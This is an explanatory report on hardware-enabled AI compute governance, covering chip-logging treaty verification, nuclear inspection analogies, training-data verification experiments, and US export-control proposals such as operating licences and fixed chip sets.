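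Shavit calculated that using fewer chips for longer would hardly help a Prover hide a training run, because a longer run goes through more rounds of inspection. Even making the run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

Several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips to a joint training run, perhaps on a government's orders. To catch this, an international Verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit imagined 10 million of them, more than five times the number in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run the size of Chinchilla-280B would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232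 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

This number is one of the least reliable in the proposal. It rests on a guess about how fast an untried procedure would be, and it leaves out the staff who would check transcripts and track chips from the factories.

### What the scheme could not do

Shavit acknowledged that the system could not monitor every chip. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to locate them. Developers could also try to train on gaming processors, although these communicate much more slowly (64 gigabytes a second for an Nvidia RTX 4090, compared with 900 for an H100). Because of these unmonitored chips, the system cannot reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

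It also excludes small training runs, because policing them would mean monitoring people's personal computers, though some small models, such as those that guide drones, can be dangerous. If someone completes a forbidden run, others can copy the model undetectably and use it on ordinary hardware.

Chips cannot easily distinguish AI training from other work. Until they could, Shavit's proposal would have to exempt some chips from logging. Its guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover allowed the Verifier to monitor, and a forbidden run could take place on the rest. Shavit hoped that Verifiers could press Provers to enrol more of their chips over time.

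A rival country would also find it hard to trust the firmware, because the chipmaker might work with the Prover to build in a secret way of switching off the log. Shavit recommended open designs for the part of the chip that protects its keys, so that suspicious governments could examine them, but he left supply-chain attacks as an unsolved problem.

The argument also depends on the transcript check, for which he had promising ideas but no solution. He described the paper as a high-level design that isolated open problems, and accepted that the design would have to change or offer weaker guarantees if those problems could not be solved.

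### What nuclear inspectors had managed

Shavit modeled his proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which the IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how well such inspections had worked for three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, but earlier and weaker systems did fail. Baker wrote the study as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team.

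The failures of nuclear safeguards are instructive for AI chips. Under the IAEA's original agreements, countries declared their nuclear facilities and inspectors checked the material there. No country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities elsewhere, and inspectors failed to detect them. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

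Baker cites experts who say the negotiators had assumed that intelligence services would find any secret plant, that most countries could not build one, and that nobody would accept inspectors with wider access. After Iraq, dozens of countries agreed to Additional Protocols, which let the IAEA investigate suspicious sites almost anywhere in a country. Baker counts these protocols among the strong systems, but they have rarely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while one was in force, and the IAEA did detect undeclared activity there.

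Shavit's sampling equation covers only the chips in the directory, so it misses undeclared chips, as the original safeguards missed undeclared material. Baker therefore described in detail how governments might find them. Instruments on the machines in chip factories would measure production, while monitors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments. Analysts would watch purchases of manufacturing equipment and search satellite images for hidden data centres, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious buildings. Baker counted at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips and three against tampering with declared ones.

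He considered the combination highly reliable because similar methods had worked for nuclear material. That is encouraging, but the IAEA learned of the secret nuclear sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly through tips from intelligence services.

Baker also compared the effort required with that of the IAEA, which carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Estimates of the number of large data centres in the world ranged from 100 to 1,000, and fewer still held advanced AI chips. To calculate the number of chips to inspect, he used a simpler formula, F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N), where F is the number of inspection rounds a year, M the number of chips a violation needs and N the total number of chips. For Chinchilla-280B on 100,000 chips with monthly rounds, it gives about 719 chip inspections a year instead of 758, because it assumes that every chip in the run holds evidence.

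He then assumed an extreme future with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would require using 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually, compared with the roughly 140,000 items he estimated the IAEA examines. Interruptions to data centres might cost 0.006% of the world's economic output, compared with 0.002% for interruptions to nuclear plants. Baker warned that these calculations were extremely rough, but they suggest that the number of inspections would not make a treaty impossible.

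Politics could be a bigger obstacle. Countries feared that inspectors would spy on them, and the Soviet Union refused any inspections under the first arms agreements of the 1970s. Later treaties allowed inspections but limited what inspectors could see. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to do the same for AI models.

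Every strong nuclear verification system also grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker concluded that AI verification would face mostly familiar difficulties if researchers first developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if governments first set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. He conceded that countries would probably be willing to spend less on verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they saw AI as a lower priority.

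### Testing the transcript check

In July 2023, Shavit and two colleagues from Toronto tried out part of the missing transcript check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). They considered a Prover who hands over a finished model, its checkpoints and the data that supposedly produced it, and studied whether a Verifier could detect a false account of the data using a small fraction of the compute needed for training.

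Their first tool prevents the Prover from fabricating a training history. The Prover hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of any item produces a completely different order. The Prover therefore cannot design fake data to push the model in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on that data.

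The second tool relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues believed nobody had documented. They found that a model's memorisation of a text tends to jump just after the model trains on it and then fade. They defined memorisation as the average loss on texts kept out of training minus the loss on the text in question, where "loss" measures how badly the model predicts a text. A Verifier can look for that jump at each checkpoint using only a small sample of the data.

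The size of the jumps also reveals skipped data. The test uses a cutoff below which the smallest tenth of changes fall among texts that were never in the training set. If the model really trained on a segment, very few of the segment's texts will fall below that cutoff. If the Prover skipped half of the segment, that half will behave like unseen text, so a tenth of it, or about 5% of the whole segment, will fall below the cutoff. Dividing 5% by 10% gives an estimate of 50%, an upper bound on the share of data that the Prover left out.

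The main experiments used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

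- **Gluing two runs together.** The Prover reports the start of one run and the end of another, hiding what happened earlier in the second. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- **Inventing checkpoints in between.** To smooth over the jump, the Prover averages two real checkpoints in varying proportions. The invented checkpoints lacked the normal memorisation pattern, and a 1% sample of the data was enough to see this.
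- **Adding undeclared data.** The researchers added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more material in the form of code from GitHub. The memorisation test missed both, because the Verifier cannot test data it doesn't know about. The weights did change more than usual in that segment, and retraining it exposed the discrepancy.
- **Leaving out declared data.** The estimate separated honest segments from ones with data missing, even at the smallest level tested, 5%. It worked for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but not for the smallest.

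The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step, and the protocol does it about four times for 1% of the data. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional compute, as does retraining a few random ones. The Verifier needs the random checks in case the Prover has added data throughout the run, so that no segment looks unusual.

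Choi and colleagues reported that their methods handled all the practical attacks on Proof-of-Learning published by then. They tested the gluing and averaging attacks in experiments and ruled out fake starting weights and artificial data by argument. They did not claim the methods were secure against new attacks. A Prover who adds a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection, so the tests cannot find a copyrighted book or a planted backdoor. A Prover might also hide extra training by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, or combine several attacks that fail individually.

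The test models were also tiny. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than Chinchilla-280B. Encouragingly, the memorisation effect became clearer in larger models. But the defence that fixes the order of the data doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more for their leading models than they did in 2023.

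Choi and colleagues assumed that the Verifier could see the data, weights and code and would keep them secret. They left confidentiality to future work and pointed to Shavit's trusted cluster as one possible answer. Their method also starts from a model the Prover has disclosed. They compared it to inspecting a declared missile under New START, rather than to the IAEA's monitoring of uranium enrichment. A Verifier would still need the chip logs and the directory to discover a secret model.

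### Export controls in the treaty proposals

Shavit published his design five months after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In his introduction, he described those controls as an example of what governments do when they can't distinguish harmful training from beneficial training. He argued that if the two countries agreed on permitted uses for the restricted chips and could verify that Chinese companies kept to them, it might be possible to prevent or reverse future restrictions. He made a similar case to chipmakers, saying they might be able to resume sales in markets they had lost.

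He also expected export controls to help with verification. Companies and governments already tracked some chips to enforce the controls, and his directory would extend that practice. He thought Western governments would probably need better tracking for enforcement with or without a treaty. In Baker's proposal, countries that joined an AI treaty could use export controls together to keep their industries competitive.

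Export enforcement was already part of the discussion in March 2023, but Shavit's system needs the Prover's continuing consent, because the Prover has to keep transcripts, report its logs and let inspectors examine its chips. Shavit did not design it to impose controls on an unwilling buyer.

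## The US government's first inquiries, 2023 to January 2025

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for a way to build limits into chip hardware that would work without any agreement from the buyer. The request was the second of seven questions for comment at the end of the preamble to the rule that closed the gap Nvidia had used to sell the A800 and H800 in China.

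The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2023) listed several of the comment topics in a summary of the new rules but left this question out. In January 2024, CNAS cited the question as a sign that the United States was interested in on-chip governance.

### What BIS asked for

BIS wanted ways to stop large numbers of AI chips from working together to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means it has both civilian and military uses. BIS might exempt a product from export classes 3A090 and 4A090 if it had an effective limit of this kind.

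The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a manufacturer selling a set of up to 256 AI chips, together with their ordinary processors and network cards. The chips would communicate at full speed within the set, but traffic between the set and anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Later writers call this a fixed set.

Each device might identify itself as a member by sending the others a cryptographic signature, made with a private key stored in a tamperproof part of its silicon. A device would presumably give full-speed access only to devices whose signatures it recognised.

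Nvidia had avoided the 2022 controls by slowing the links on its chips, and in October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion. BIS's example brought back a much stricter limit on speed and applied it to a whole set of chips instead of one.

A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would seriously hinder ordinary methods of training one model across several groups of chips. The groups normally exchange updates after every step, and each update is about as large as the model. For a model with 280 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, an update is 560 gigabytes and would take more than nine minutes to send. Over 50,000 steps, the chips would spend almost eleven months waiting. Each group has to both send and receive, so limiting one direction is enough to cause this delay. The limit would be a weaker obstacle to methods designed around it, because developers can compress their updates or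 exchange them less often.

A buyer could also use only one set and train for longer. A set of 256 H100s running at full speed would take nearly 15 months to complete Shavit's Chinchilla-280B run.

BIS asked for specific designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for the likely demand and the time and cost of bringing them to market. It also invited suggestions for other hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models. RAND took up the exemption idea in a 2024 paper.

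The example had an important advantage over an expiring licence or a location check, because the set would not need to contact anyone after the sale. But it depended entirely on the tamperproof key store. A buyer with one extracted key might be able to pass off an outside device as a member of the set. American inspectors would not have access to a set sold openly in China, and a state might help the owner attack it.

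### What the exemption could have been worth

Under the October 2023 rule, BIS would normally refuse licences to send the controlled chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country also needed a licence. An exemption from the two export classes would have let a manufacturer sell limited versions of its best chips to many of these customers without a licence, although BIS did not offer to lift its separate restrictions on particular buyers and uses.

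A limit in the hardware would also have drawn a clearer line than some of those in the rule, because it would not have depended on how the maker described the product. BIS treated certain chips more leniently if their makers had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. The Software & Information Industry Association (2024), a trade body with over 400 member companies, complained that a firm reselling someone else's chips could not know how the maker had designed or marketed them. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) described the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer ones as partly intractable.

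The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), however, had only raised the exemption as a possibility. It published the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, BIS did this with its chip rules partly to keep buyers from stockpiling. Most of the new controls took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS later extended the comment deadline from 18 December 2023 to 17 January 2024.

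### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024), whose members account for more than 99% of US semiconductor industry revenue, replied on the last day. It offered 21 pages of detailed corrections and requests on most of the rule, but gave the hardware question one paragraph, which it called a "cautionary note".

The association objected mainly on commercial grounds. It argued that designing and building a mechanism would cost money, but that more harm would come from customers avoiding American chips because they worried about privacy or thought the US government might monitor their use. The SIA also thought it highly unlikely that such mechanisms could track semiconductors, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

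The tracking objection did not address what BIS had asked about, which was chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090. High-end data-centre AI chips are a minute fraction of the trillion chips. BIS's example did not ask for tracking either. Devices in a fixed set would check which devices belonged to it, but would not need to report their location or their work to anyone.

The worry about customers is harder to dismiss, because a buyer may distrust a mechanism even if it does only what its maker claims. The SIA said that overseas markets accounted for over 80% of US semiconductor sales, and China alone for 35% in 2022. It argued that foreign companies, including companies to which the controls did not apply, were already "designing out" American parts because they were unsure what future rules would cover. A mechanism controlled by an American firm would give them another reason to avoid American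 parts.

The SIA did not estimate how much a hardware limit would reduce sales, or weigh that loss against the sales an exemption might recover, which was the bargain BIS had suggested. It also did not answer the questions about cost, timing and demand, although its members were among the few organisations able to. It proposed discussing more precise technical thresholds in a government advisory committee, and asked BIS to exclude chips sold from stock to the general public.

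### The case in favour

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the idea. In the institute's submission, *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) argued that export controls were imprecise because they restricted buyers instead of uses. They said that if a chip could enforce limits on its use, American firms could sell to low-risk Chinese customers again. They also expected smuggling to grow as the rules expanded, and thought hardware limits would be less vulnerable to it.

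That second argument does not fit the exemption very well. The exemption would apply to limited products that manufacturers sold openly, so a smuggler could still buy unrestricted chips in another country unless BIS required the limit in those chips too. Chaudhry and Klein also hoped that on-chip mechanisms could eventually handle most enforcement, and they urged BIS to consider requiring advanced chips to have secure enclaves, protected areas of memory much like the TEEs described earlier.

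They offered a demonstration as evidence that the technology was ready. The institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, had built a system for an owner who leases a model to a borrower but doesn't trust the borrower with the weights. The model runs on the borrower's machines, inside the secure enclave of an Intel processor. The owner gets reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does and can shut the model down remotely.

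Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that the system was not ready for use. It was too slow, because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and it needed defences against some attacks on the hardware. It also solved a different problem from the one BIS had raised. The enclave protected a finished model that its owner wanted to keep secret, whereas a cluster limit has to stop a chip's owner from training a new model. They listed a cluster limit as one possibility for future work. The hardware would need remote approval to operate in a cluster above a certain size or speed.

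The two submissions contradict each other on cost and privacy. Chaudhry and Klein said that the security features on existing chips were enough to avoid serious design costs, and that mechanisms without secret channels would meet less resistance. The chip industry had objected on privacy grounds five weeks before the date on their submission. Chaudhry and Klein were also more confident in existing hardware than CNAS, which wanted the features hardened first.

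### Would a limit on large clusters be enough?

The CNAS comments to BIS, dated 21 February 2024 like the institute's, raise a difficulty for the exemption, though they do not present it as a reply to that question. They compare what BIS wanted to prevent with the number of chips each kind of AI system requires. Training a cutting-edge foundation model at a reasonable cost took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, while leading specialised models for writing code, predicting protein sequences, recognising images or guiding robots took only tens to hundreds.

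BIS had justified the controls by citing surveillance, weapons design and military planning as well as large general models. With 256 chips, a buyer could still train many of the specialised models that CNAS considered increasingly relevant to those uses. BIS acknowledged that its example would allow training "at a small or medium scale". The exemption therefore made sense only if the largest models were the main danger or the United States was willing to accept the smaller ones in return for sales.

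The CNAS researchers recommended enforcement measures that relied little on new hardware. They proposed a registry of AI chips, random inspections, and new country groups based on the risk of diversion. They estimated that without a change in enforcement, buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. A registry and random inspections were also central to Shavit's treaty scheme, but the CNAS researchers proposed using them to find chips that had gone to the wrong buyer, without examining what the chips had trained.

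### Reporting large training runs

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule proposed in September 2024, the order covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. These companies would have to report to the government on an ongoing basis. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster would also have to report it. The order also directed that American cloud companies report large training runs by their foreign customers.

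The order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Reaching it would take about 11,600 H100s running at full speed for 100 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. One of the 256-chip sets in BIS's example could pass this lower threshold in under five days. The two policies, issued in the same month, therefore treated small clusters quite differently.

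A reporting duty based on the number of operations requires someone to count them. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could understate its total, and a regulator with only the developer's records would have trouble proving it. The performance counters on today's chips would not be reliable proof, because they can be reset.

The Software & Information Industry Association said cloud companies could not fill the gap either, because they generally have no access to their customers' work, which is encrypted, and customers regard their training data and methods as trade secrets. It was answering BIS's first question, about foreign customers who train models on rented chips, and argued that any duty to report should fall on the customer. It thought the executive order already dealt with the issue and warned that overlapping rules would push customers to foreign providers. Researchers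 at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, answered only the first question. Neither organisation answered the question about hardware.

According to CNAS, a chip that could measure its own work and sign the result would let a developer prove how much computing a training run had used without handing over the model or the data. A cloud company would not have to inspect its customer's work.

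CNAS also suggested that the government might one day want proof of which data a developer had used, because the threshold was lower for biological models. It pointed to a method that Choi and colleagues had tested only on models far below either threshold. CNAS thought such proof might be most useful for foreign developers who rented American computing power or bought American chips. The same technique could therefore be used for a treaty, a domestic reporting law or an export control, depending on who demanded the proof.

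This was a possible use of the order, but the order did not require it. Companies had to submit reports, which they could do without new features in their chips.

BIS took more than ten months after the order to propose a rule carrying out the duty, which it published on 11 September 2024. It planned to collect reports every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, replied that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones.

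### What had become policy by January 2025

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected and clarified its October 2023 chip controls (BIS, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, 2024). In December, it added controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and clarified how the controls apply to certain software keys (BIS, 2024). The key provisions cover the export of keys and do not require a chip to check for one before it runs.

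The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before the change of administration. The rule expanded controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them, to regulate the worldwide spread of large clusters. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced models for the first time, unless their developers had released them publicly. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

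When President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, BIS had still not turned the exemption it suggested in October 2023 into an export rule. Manufacturers had little reason to pay to develop a fixed set, because they had no assurance that they could sell it in China. The proposed reporting rule was also unfinished, and Trump revoked the executive order behind it. That May, members of Congress tried to require location checks, which BIS had not mentioned in its question.

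## Operating licences and cluster limits: the designs of early 2024

BIS asked for designs in October 2023, and two American think tanks published some in January 2024. CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on 8 January, in collaboration with IAPS. RAND's working paper followed on 18 January, a day after the comment period closed. Both papers included a scheme in which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and RAND's also included a limit on which chips can work together. In April, James Petrie described how manufacturers could add licences to chips that customers already owned.

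### The CNAS security module

CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, if rules require an operating licence, that the chip has a current one. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from running.

The first check goes further than secure boot, which only establishes that firmware is genuine. Aarne and colleagues wanted to force users to install the repaired version once someone finds a flaw. But a chip without a network connection can't detect that a newer version exists. One remedy would be for the issuer to link the two checks by granting the next licence only for the new firmware.

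An operating licence is a digital key, specific to one chip, that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS compared it to the product keys that unlock commercial software and noted that some companies already license hardware this way.

Licences let the issuer act against a user who doesn't cooperate, whereas verification needs the user to make a claim about what a chip has done so that someone else can check it. If a developer refuses a check that the law requires, or turns out to have acquired its chips in breach of an export agreement, the issuer can decline to renew the licences, and the chips stop when their current licences run out.

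CNAS stressed that none of this requires secret monitoring or back doors. That does not fully answer the industry's worry about foreign customers, because new firmware can change a chip's rules after the sale. A foreign buyer would have to trust the rules in force at purchase and any that Washington might add later. CNAS saw the ability to change the rules as an advantage, because governments could require the security features in the most powerful chips, leave them unused, and respond quickly if a new danger appeared.

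AI chips at the time had some parts of the module, and CNAS thought firms could probably fill the gaps with moderate effort. Governments would also need a way to track who owned each data-centre chip and, in some cases, inspectors to look for tampering. CNAS wanted the mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with limited ones on consumer GPUs if the United States later put those GPUs under export control.

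### How much protection a chip needs

CNAS considered three settings, which it called minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. An "adversary" here is anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. In a minimally adversarial setting, the chip's owner has little interest in attacking the chip. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner attacks it only if nobody is likely to find out, and in an openly adversarial one, the owner doesn't care who finds out.

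Shavit had designed his treaty scheme for covert adversaries, countries that might cheat but wanted to look innocent. Export enforcement could involve all three settings. A cloud company in an allied country may have no reason to tamper with its chips, a reseller may quietly pass chips on, and a state laboratory in China could take chips apart without fear of an American inspection.

CNAS proposed introducing the protection in stages. First, manufacturers would use a firmware update to add an early version of the operating licence to exported chips and link it to the terms of the export licence. CNAS suggested this as an extra precaution for sales already going ahead to places with a high risk of diversion. The next stage would be tamper-evident hardware, which might be secure enough where inspectors could occasionally visit. Later chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would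 make inspections less necessary and would be the only stage suitable for data centres that inspectors cannot enter.

CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and 4 years of "involved technical effort". This estimate covers the engineering, but not the time needed to persuade firms to start or to replace chips already in use. CNAS recommended that the White House set up a working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, to get the mechanisms built into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. Outside laboratories could develop some parts, such as tamper-proof enclosures. CNAS also wanted a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips, and export licences that varied with the destination and the chip's protection.

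### Export controls first, treaties later

Aarne and colleagues called export enforcement an "especially promising near-term application" and listed international agreements among later applications. They argued that broad export controls harmed American firms, encouraged foreign companies to remove American technology from their supply chains, and were hard to enforce. If unauthorised buyers could not use the chips, BIS could rely less on broad restrictions and more on rules for particular users and uses.

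The mechanisms were attractive for treaties because they could provide a trustworthy way to check claims about training. CNAS thought this would let governments consider arrangements quicker and more flexible than the IAEA, on which Shavit had modelled his scheme. In a Wired article that CNAS excerpted that month, Fist compared the mechanisms to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests.

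The January 2024 CNAS report that coined the term "on-chip governance" already put export enforcement ahead of treaty verification. It predicted that the same hardware would serve both purposes, but a treaty would need agreement between governments, while the Commerce Department could attach conditions to American exports immediately. The common claim that priorities moved from verifying treaties to enforcing export controls therefore can't describe a change at CNAS after that date.

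### An offer to chipmakers

CNAS expected the firms that design and sell AI chips to do most of the development, so it proposed an incentive borrowed from vaccine policy, the advance market commitment. Under this arrangement, a government signs a binding contract that guarantees a market for a product once someone has developed it. A company can then pay for the research without worrying that there will be no buyers.

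In CNAS's version, an "advance export market commitment", the Commerce Department would promise chip firms access to foreign markets if they built a specified set of security features into their controlled products. CNAS suggested several possible promises:

- The department would not extend export controls to new jurisdictions.
- It would relax its policy of normally refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China.
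- It would move towards controls on particular uses and users.

The department would assess what attackers could do in each market, together with the intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security, and choose the required features accordingly. CNAS expected the offer to work without public money because export restrictions had cost chip firms so much revenue.

The comparison with vaccines has a weakness. A government that promises to buy a vaccine can estimate the cost in advance, but one that promises to keep an export market open gives up some of its freedom to respond to a war, or to the discovery that someone has broken the security module. If it keeps that freedom, a firm deciding whether to begin work that could take up to four years has less reason to rely on the promise. The department also couldn't guarantee that foreign customers would want the chips.

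In December 2024, CNAS proposed a narrower scheme called conditional export licensing. The Commerce Department would define a set of hardware features, and exported hardware with those features would be exempt from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* developed a similar arrangement and recommended staggered deadlines, because firms could add some features quickly but would need years of research for others.

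### RAND's offline licence

In RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues looked for technical ways to earn the exemption from export classes 3A090 and 4A090 that BIS had suggested in October. They introduced the concept of the hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) and discussed two such mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set. According to RAND's abstract, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they examined how HEMs could support export controls, who might attack them and how, and what protections could help.

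Offline licensing is close to CNAS's operating licence. The regulator signs a message granting one chip a set amount of computing. The chip measures its own work and halts when it has used up that amount. "Offline" means that the chip can check the licence without a connection to the regulator, so an owner can carry a licence by hand to a machine that is not on a network.

The licence requirement can disable a stolen or smuggled chip, as long as nobody keeps renewing its licence. It restricts what an approved owner trains, or how many chips the owner uses together, only if the regulator makes such limits a condition of renewal.

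Honest owners have to apply for licences and install them, although software could do most of this. They also depend on the regulator, whose delays could stop their machines. Kulp and colleagues pointed out that switching a chip off also erases the rest of its current allowance, a drawback shared by the design in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). To store the remaining allowance securely, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not.

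A chip without a licence also cannot do any kind of work, even weather forecasting or medical research. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals, including firmware licensing, for offering only on-or-off control, and proposes hardware that could slow AI work to varying degrees.

### RAND's fixed set

In BIS's example, the 256 chips were a fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, explain that the manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and authorise each one in advance to connect only to the others. A root of trust, a protected component that the other security checks rely on, would help verify that the connections were genuine. The chips should also detect unauthorised changes to the pod and stop working if they find any.

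A fixed set keeps small clusters from becoming large ones. It could also help with consumer hardware, which governments find difficult to separate from data-centre chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) quotes RAND's aim of preventing "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". Someone who plays games on one graphics card would hardly notice the limit. The paper treats the engineering as unsolved. Designers might be able to build on existing security modules, or might need new protocols and hardware. Nobody had settled how chips in separate machines could jointly prove which of them belonged to a cluster.

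A fixed set has no licence to renew, so officials cannot switch it off by refusing renewal. A buyer barred from having the chips could therefore use a diverted pod indefinitely for any workload small enough to run on it.

The size of the set matters a great deal to honest users. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, but the model still has to fit in their memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which adapts RAND's idea for treaties, gives the example of Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 gigabytes. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, hold only 640 gigabytes, so a set of eight would be too small to run the model at that precision. A set of 256 would have ample room, and a slow external link would barely affect its users, because the text going in and out is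 tiny compared with the model. At four bytes per token, a link of 1 gigabyte per second carries 250 million tokens per second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests aiming for bandwidth limits that would make large training runs take about 100 times longer. BIS's figure of 1 gigabyte a second might not achieve this. If the groups of chips exchanged full updates after each of 50,000 steps, this limit would add almost eleven months of waiting to the 30-day Chinchilla-280B run, making it about 12 times as long. Making it 100 times as long would require a limit of about 0.1 gigabytes a second.

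Training methods that need less communication would weaken either limit. If the groups exchanged updates only once every hundred steps, and the model learned just as well, the limit of 1 gigabyte a second would add about three days to the 30-day run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research in which developers achieved comparable performance with much less bandwidth, and concludes that fixed sets may quickly lose their value. Keeping them effective would require repeatedly tightening the limit or making the sets smaller, until the restrictions interfered with running large models.

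Broken chips are another problem for honest users. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators must periodically replace units. If 5% of chips failed each year, a 256-chip set would lose about 13. The manufacturer could include spares or authorise replacements later, but later authorisation would mean the set needed outside contact after all. A dishonest owner could also report working chips as broken and use the replacements to enlarge the set.

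### Petrie's firmware version

Petrie wanted the simplest licence that could be in use within a year. CNAS and RAND had surveyed several mechanisms, so neither had worked out a licensing scheme in detail. Petrie described his own design, which he had not built, as a "somewhat opinionated best guess".

He considered two hardware features essential:

- **Firmware verification and rollback protection**, so that an owner can't install altered firmware or return to a version without the licence check.
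- **Permanent memory that is difficult for an attacker to modify**, to record which licences the chip has used and to hold a device number unique to the chip. Without such memory, the chip would have to request a new licence every time it started.

He rated three other features as of medium importance: attestation of the firmware version and licence use, several independent meters, and packaging that reveals or resists tampering.

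An Nvidia product brief says the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection needs secure permanent memory, so Petrie inferred that the H100 has both essential features. He could not tell how much of that memory was free for recording licences.

The chip would measure its use in clock cycles, the ticks that time its operations. All AI chips can count cycles, and the count corresponds closely to running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. The count doesn't show what the chip is computing, but Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off. He therefore expected the work to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limit, which had to recognise one kind of calculation. He roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version.

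Petrie's estimates are much shorter than CNAS's 18 months to 4 years because they cover firmware, whereas CNAS saw most of the difficulty in protecting the hardware. He expected a hardware version to follow in two to four years and to use the same licences, so regulators could set up the approval system in the meantime.

### One chip, from sale to lapse

Suppose a cloud company abroad legally buys an H100 with the device number 4817. At the factory, Nvidia has loaded firmware that contains the regulator's public key and has raised the rollback counter so that the chip will reject older firmware. The company sends the device number to the regulator, perhaps with details of its business and the chip's location and intended use. It could use a web portal or even email.

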